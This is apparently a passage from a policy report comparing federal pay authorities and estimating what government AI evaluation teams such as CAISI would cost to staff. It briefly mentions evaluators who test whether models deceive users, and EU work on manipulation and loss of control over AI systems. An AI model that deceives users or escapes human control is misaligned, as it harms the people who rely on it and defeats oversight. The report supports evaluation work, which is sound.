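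The FDA first used the power in February 2018, 14 months after the law passed. It began by using the higher scale mainly for leaders, then extended it to technical staff. Citeline's *US FDA Expands 'Cures' Hiring Authority To Fill Variety Of Open Positions*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade press, reported about 80 appointments by then, while the office that reviews new drugs was still "very understaffed".

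GAO found that by 2022 the three FDA centers that oversee drugs, biological products and medical devices were using the higher pay scale both to hire and to retain staff. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that the centers took different approaches. The biologics center used the scale for individual cases, such as cancer and blood specialists, and for senior leaders. It was wary of going further because it is small and had to fund the higher pay from its own budget. The drug center began with posts it considered critical, then decided to use the scale as widely as possible.

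The drug center put both existing staff and recruits on the higher scale. Its decision to expand suggests that managers found the power useful, but it does not measure results. The law sped up hiring and raised pay at the same time, so even a clear rise in the number of scientists would not show which change caused it.

The same law also let the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, expand a special corps of senior scientists from 500 to 2,000 members and pay them up to $400,000, according to Mezher (2020), in *GAO finds HHS not using new authority for hiring top scientists*. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2020) reports that by May 2020, more than three years after the law passed, the department was still preparing guidance and had not used the new authority.

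### The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and natural gas pipelines, is probably the agency most like the NRC. It needs engineers and lawyers with experience in the energy industry, and it recovers its costs through fees on companies. Members of Congress who wanted to raise its pay pointed to the SEC as a precedent, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Reps. Olson, Green introduce bill to improve recruiting of FERC staff*. The Congressional Budget Office expected their bill to add about $12 million a year to the fees.

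The bill the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) passed that December would have required regular reports on hiring, vacancies, pay and efforts to keep scientific and technical staff. Such reports could have shown what a pay rise achieves, but nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison for FERC. FERC's case therefore shows only that lawmakers found the SEC's example persuasive.

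FERC's recruitment problem may also be hard to solve with higher salaries. *FERC policy chief frets about agency's staff openings*, an E&E News article, describes a long-standing shortage of electrical engineers across the energy industry and cites a survey in which 89 percent of US solar companies had trouble hiring in 2021. A higher federal salary can move some engineers from utilities to FERC, but it will take years to attract more people into the profession.

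### Critical position pay

Agencies have rarely used critical position pay. In 2002 the SEC reported that no more than a handful of people across the government were receiving it. Officials nicknamed it the "Nobel Laureate" provision because they thought only a candidate of that standing would qualify. The SEC decided it was not worth applying.

OPM gave no count of appointments when it announced the salary limits of up to $400,000 that the President approved in 2026, and no agency seems to have published one since. In the same announcement, OPM said that Tech Force, its separate program for recruiting technologists, had hired roughly 200 people across more than 20 agencies. Only one of those hires came directly from a partner company. Tech Force does not depend on $400,000 salaries, so its hiring does not show whether such salaries attract people.

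### Comparing the cases with nuclear engineering and AI

The SEC and FERC are the closest comparisons for nuclear engineering. The SEC had a pay gap of up to 40 percent with other regulators and a larger one with law firms, while nuclear power companies pay the median engineer about 13 percent more than the federal government does. If a partial raise helped the SEC keep lawyers, a similar raise should help the NRC at least as much per person. Almost everyone at the SEC got the raise, so the NRC would probably have to use its power to raise existing salaries, not only its 210 special appointments, to get a comparable result.

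The SEC was losing people early in their careers, and by 1999 its departing examiners had served an average of only 1.9 years. By contrast, two-thirds of the permanent staff who left the NRC in 2025 and early 2026 retired. A higher pay scale would therefore probably help the NRC recruit new engineers more than it would have helped keep the ones who left.

The FDA's recruiting problem falls between those of nuclear engineering and AI. Some of its specialists are very scarce and can earn company shares in industry, but it also hires many scientists whose industry pay is closer to the federal scale. Its experience is most relevant to the NRC posts that are hardest to fill, such as fuel specialists, and to AI evaluators who do not come from the leading firms.

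Homeland Security is the closest comparison for frontier AI. It competes with technology firms, many of its posts need security clearance, and its normal salary limit is the Vice President's salary, the same limit that H.R. 9363 proposes for CAISI. The pay gap with industry is probably wider in AI, but CAISI would need to fill only 15 posts, fewer than Homeland Security filled in its disappointing first year.

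Time could be a greater problem than numbers. CAISI would not need to build a whole personnel system, so it should be able to start sooner than Homeland Security, which took seven years. Even the FDA's 14 months would use up almost a quarter of the five years in which H.R. 9363 would allow higher salaries.

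## Who can recruit frontier AI researchers, and at what cost?

Even if Congress passed H.R. 9363, CAISI would have to persuade people who can build or test the most capable models to work there. AISI in Britain, the EU AI Office, universities that host national institutes and non-profit evaluators want the same people, and so would a new contracted laboratory if some American proposals succeed. The existing organizations' experience helps to show how much pay limits recruitment at each, and whether one more employer would bring in new people.

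### CAISI's recruits

CAISI has hired a few frontier AI researchers on federal salaries. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to become its director. Both men could almost certainly have earned several times as much at an AI firm. Transformer's newsletter article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that many people think the center has some of the best technical staff in Washington.

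Burns was a frontier researcher willing to accept government pay, but the White House removed him after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, according to Transformer. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department official who said the department had decided on a different direction. The department instead chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall stepped down after three months, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and the director of NIST took over as acting head.

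The staff had first come under threat a year earlier, in February 2025, when Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, mainly those on probation. The AI institute was little more than a year old, so many of its staff were probably recent hires. Fortune described the institute as "effectively done for". It survived under a new name, but candidates now know that a job there could disappear quickly.

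Mahmood's brief for the America First Policy Institute put the center's full-time staff at 20 to 30. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that staff had left the center, but not how many. By then the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior officials out of the center, which would be at least a tenth of its staff by Mahmood's figure.

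The work itself may also have become less attractive. Experts who give up most of a private salary usually hope to publish or to influence policy. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and that the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. However, the center still tests frontier models, according to Transformer's sources, and some people told the Associated Press that moving it closer to the President could bring it more prominence and money, which would help with recruitment.

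### Who can apply to CAISI

The pay gap matters less for CAISI jobs that require a high-level security clearance. In a notice for cyber experts, NIST requires applicants to hold a current top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence, which rules out nearly everyone who has worked only at an AI firm. Most suitable candidates probably work for military and intelligence agencies or their contractors, and those in government earn salaries much closer to CAISI's. Faster clearances for people who already understand AI would help fill these jobs more than a higher salary limit would.

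The rules for a job on the team that tracks AI progress are much looser. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* requires experience related to information technology, which can come from paid work, unpaid work or training. Applicants must demonstrate attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. These general standards for federal computing jobs allow a talented programmer without a degree to qualify, but they do little to identify people who can test a frontier model, so the center's managers have to do that themselves.

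Both notices describe a "severe shortage of candidates". Agencies must find either such a shortage or a critical hiring need before they can use direct-hire authority, so the phrase meets a legal requirement as much as it describes the number of applicants.

### CAISI's budget

CAISI's budget may limit its size more than its salaries do. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request from House members for full funding of NIST's AI work, puts total funding for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, at $1.85 billion. CAISI received about half a percent of that. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government computing. The loan was spread over two years and brought CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

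The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published the most detailed estimate of what the center needs. IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200, the General Schedule ceiling in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and overhead, a ratio it checked against NIST's budget. That makes about $350,000 per employee. IFP then adds 10 percent for other overhead, and to that subtotal adds 10 percent for outside contracts and 8 percent for computing, so each employee costs about $454,000 a year.

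The table applies that figure to the budgets under discussion.

| Budget | Amount a year | Staff it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 22 |
| Appropriation plus half the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | 44 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's estimate for all the center's assigned tasks | $84 million | 185 |
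| Obernolte's estimate | $100 million | 220 |

The headcounts in the first two rows are close to the 20 to 30 people CAISI reportedly has, which suggests that the center employs about as many people as it can afford. If so, raising salaries without increasing its budget would reduce its staff.

AISI's funding is also consistent with IFP's estimate of $84 million. Transformer says that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press says CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's. The two reports agree if Transformer counted the loan and the Associated Press did not. They imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million, which pays for roughly 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. This does not independently confirm IFP's estimate, because IFP used AISI as one of its benchmarks.

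Almost no one in Congress who has spoken publicly about the $20 million for CAISI in H.R. 9363 thinks it is enough. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called it "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because he could not yet say what the center needed, according to Roll Call. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. Transformer's explanation is that a House rule prevents bills from authorizing more than the Appropriations Committee's ceiling, which is $20 million for CAISI. The wider House AI bill that Cybersecurity Dive describes would give the center $300 million over three years, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

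### The EU AI Office and university institutes

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from developers and fine them, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do, and these powers are a considerable attraction for experts who care about influence.

The European Commission has recruited many of the EU AI Office's technology specialists as contract agents, who are fixed-term employees paid on a scale set by the EU's general staff rules. A new graduate in the highest category of contract agent starts at roughly €50,000 a year before allowances. Experienced specialists start higher, and all of them pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, which makes a salary in Brussels worth more than the same sum elsewhere. Even so, few people with an offer from a frontier AI firm would join the office for the money.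 The office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on legal compliance, research funding or industrial policy.

The office also buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance over three years, including work on chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. About €3 million a year would support only seven or eight people at CAISI's full cost per person. The likely bidders are universities, consultancies and specialist evaluators, and government institutes recruit from the evaluators. The contract lets the office use such people part-time but does not increase the number available.

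Singapore based its AI safety institute at a university, building it out of the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. A university can hire on academic terms, bring in doctoral students and let staff publish. This suits research on testing methods, since the people who do it often want an academic career. It is less suited to urgent, confidential tests of an unreleased model, because the university has to protect the developer's secrets in a place designed for open research.

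### Non-profit evaluators

No law caps salaries at METR or Apollo Research. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures how long and difficult a task an AI model can complete, and has advertised research salaries above the federal limit. Apollo, a London group, tests whether models deceive their users. It recruits in the same city as AISI, so a researcher there could take a job at either without moving.

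The non-profits are limited mainly by what they can raise. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment from AI firms for its evaluations. In 2024 it received a commitment of about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a fundraising program for large charitable projects. At a salary of $400,000 plus the other costs in IFP's model, that would fund about 26 researchers for one year. A non-profit can outbid the government for a small team, but it would need to raise that much every year to keep it.

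Non-profits also depend on the firms for access. The Associated Press notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation, but that the firms can restrict what evaluators see or stop using them. CAISI's agreements with the firms are voluntary too, so a researcher who joins it has no more secure access. The EU AI Office is in a stronger position because it has legal powers.

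### Laboratories and AI staff

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* is the proposal closest to the national laboratory model. It recommends that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research and development center, with the same legal form as the center that advised the NRC on nuclear waste. The federation argues that such a center could recruit "from the same pools as industry" because its staff would not be civil servants.

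The existing centers offer only limited support for this. The federation describes the AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as mainly using AI for scientific discovery, which is different from testing frontier models. The Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs for the Defense Department, is closer because it has deep expertise in building AI systems. It has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per person for salary, benefits and everything else. That is about half of what IFP estimates for salary, benefits and basic overhead at CAISI. These figures are rough and the average includes support staff, but the institute cannot be paying most of its people anything like frontier salaries, though it can pay a few of them much more.

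A laboratory's advantage in pay therefore means little until a sponsor funds it. Turnover among the AI staff of existing laboratories would be the best test of whether they can compete, and a sponsor should ask for the figures before signing a contract. I expect the laboratories to lose many of their strongest machine-learning staff to industry, because these people can move to AI firms more easily than a specialist in reactor accidents can, and for a larger raise. The laboratories probably do better with people who need classified data or very large scientific computers, which few other employers can offer.

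A new center would also be slow to start. The federation says recent ones have taken about 18 months from the first announcement, and the Commerce Department's cybersecurity center took 17 months, from April 2013 to September 2014. The department would have to show that it has enough expertise to judge the new center's work. The federation suggests that CAISI could provide the oversight, so the plan depends on CAISI keeping at least some of its experts.

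### What 50 researchers would cost

The federation's pay comparisons give a sensible range for the cost of a larger team. The federation says that people with new doctorates often receive total compensation at AI firms of twice the cap on ordinary federal pay, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. At the 2026 cap of $197,200, those multiples come to about $394,000 and $986,000. The table compares rounded figures of $400,000 and $1 million with the $195,200 in IFP's model.

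For 50 people, IFP's ratios imply $1.5 million a year for computing and $11.4 million for benefits, overhead and outside contracts. I kept both amounts the same at every salary because paying researchers more does not increase their need for office space or chips. Some benefits rise with pay, so the totals in the lower rows are slightly too low.

| Salary per researcher | Salaries for 50 | Computing | Other costs | Total a year |
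|---|---|---|---|---|
| $195,200 | $9.8 million | $1.5 million | $11.4 million | $22.7 million |
| $400,000 | $20.0 million | $1.5 million | $11.4 million | $32.9 million |
| $1,000,000 | $50.0 million | $1.5 million | $11.4 million | $62.9 million |

Paying 50 researchers at the federal salary ceiling would take almost all of CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would not cover their full cost, including expenses beyond salary. The President's request of $27 million would, but it would not cover the full cost of 50 researchers at $400,000 each. Obernolte's $100 million would cover the full cost of 50 researchers at $1 million each and leave about $37 million for the center's other work.

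Computing is the least certain item. If a high-end AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, $1.5 million would rent about 70 for a year, while the leading AI firms operate hundreds of thousands. The federation says serious evaluation needs "millions of dollars a year" in computing, but far less than the tens or hundreds of millions it can cost to create a model from scratch. Developers may let evaluators use their models for free. But evaluators have to try many ways of prompting and equipping a model to find out what it can do, and tests of long tasks use a lot of computing.

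If the team needed ten times as much computing, at about $15 million a year, computing would cost more than salaries at the federal ceiling, about three-quarters as much as salaries of $400,000 per researcher, and less than a third as much as salaries of $1 million. A government that pays ordinary salaries should therefore worry about its computing budget at least as much as its pay. At $1 million per researcher, salaries would be the larger expense under any plausible assumption.

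Few public employers could pay the two higher salaries, $400,000 and $1 million. H.R. 9363 would allow salaries of about $290,000 for 15 people. IFP suggests using NIST's existing pay categories for senior scientists, but their 2026 limit of $228,000 is only about $31,000 above the ordinary ceiling. A contracted laboratory could pay $400,000 without difficulty. A $1 million salary would exceed the limit on reimbursable contractor pay, estimated at $695,000 for 2026, and the laboratory would have to cover about $15 million a year itself for 50 people unless the agency head approved an exception.

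Few testing teams need 50 people who could earn $1 million a year. Suppose a team of 50 has five people on $1 million for the work only they can do, ten strong recent graduates on $400,000, and 35 engineers, biologists and security specialists at the federal pay ceiling. Their salaries total $15.8 million, less than a third of the $50 million needed to pay everyone $1 million. The biologists and security specialists have fewer offers from AI firms, so the ceiling is less of an obstacle to hiring them.

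### Does an outside employer widen the pool?

The federation's case for an outside center depends on recruiting people who would take a pay cut but would not join the civil service. The federation says that commercial secrecy constrains many senior researchers at firms, and that some are seeking university posts at drastically lower salaries for more freedom. The argument is plausible, and CAISI's recent record supports it, since CAISI cannot currently offer the right to publish and its leaders can lose their jobs over politics.

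An outside employer can also hire people the federal government cannot. Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens, and many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens. A laboratory or non-profit could sponsor their visas and employ them on unclassified work. AISI recruits from almost any country, which may be one reason it grew much faster than CAISI. The ability to hire non-citizens is the strongest reason to think an outside employer adds people rather than just moving them around.

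For the most senior people, though, public and non-profit employers seem to recruit from the same small pool. Christiano founded the research group whose evaluation team later became METR, and he now works at CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI took its early leaders partly from OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone who moves from METR to a new national laboratory for a slightly higher salary does not increase the number of independent experts, although the move may put their skills to better use.

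As with raises for NRC engineers, the cost per additional expert depends on how many recruits would have done similar work anyway. At a salary of $400,000, the full cost in the table is about $660,000 per researcher, so a center with 30 of them would spend about $20 million a year. If 20 of the 30 would otherwise have worked at AISI, CAISI or a non-profit, the center would add only ten people, at about $2 million each. If all 30 came from AI firms or would have gone to one, the cost per additional researcher would be $660,000. Nobody knows the proportion, but a sponsor could get some idea of it by asking recruits what other offers they had.

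Pay of $400,000 would probably attract some researchers at the level of a recent doctorate, because it matches what many firms offer them. It would attract far fewer senior researchers, who would still earn at least $600,000 a year less than in industry. Senior researchers are likely to come because of how a government behaves, such as whether it acts on their findings.

### Outside audits

New laws may increase demand faster than any new employer increases supply. Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits of AI developers, and other lawmakers are considering similar rules. According to Transformer, a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier firms to have a licensed auditor, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license and oversee the auditors.

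If six developers each needed ten technical auditors, they would need 60 people in total, at least twice CAISI's reported staff and more than half the technical team at AISI. Audit firms would bill the developers, so they could pay far more than a government, and they would look for people with experience of official testing. CAISI could lose staff to these firms while needing more staff to supervise them. A nuclear regulator has the same problem when reactor companies hire the inspectors it has trained.

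The effect may be smaller if audits mostly check whether a firm followed its own safety procedures, because lawyers, security specialists and experienced auditors can do much of that work with help from a few AI researchers. Audits could also increase the supply of evaluators in the long run, because graduates are more likely to train as evaluators when the job has a career path outside government. That would take years, though, and audits would need people immediately.

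### Can AI tools replace some of the experts?

Some of the work looks easy to automate. IFP points out that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the test question was flawed. Another model can do a first reading quickly. AI tools can also write test code and run the same test on every new model. IFP expects most of the engineering work to come early, since a finished test can be reused for years. I think that is optimistic for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a test that every model passes no longer distinguishes among them.

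Judging the results is harder to automate. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. The final booking may look correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and only someone who examines every step will notice. A model can examine the steps too, but the evaluator must first establish that it can detect the mistakes that matter. CAISI treats this as an open research question, and its projects include assessing methods in which one model grades another. Using a firm's model to grade that firm's other models would also be a problem for a government.

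If tools let one researcher do the work of two, a team of 25 paid $400,000 each could do the work of 50 people at the federal ceiling for almost the same total salary, $10 million. Automation could therefore let a government raise pay without a larger salary budget, but it would also increase computing costs. It would reduce the need for junior evaluators more than for senior ones, who are the hardest to recruit.
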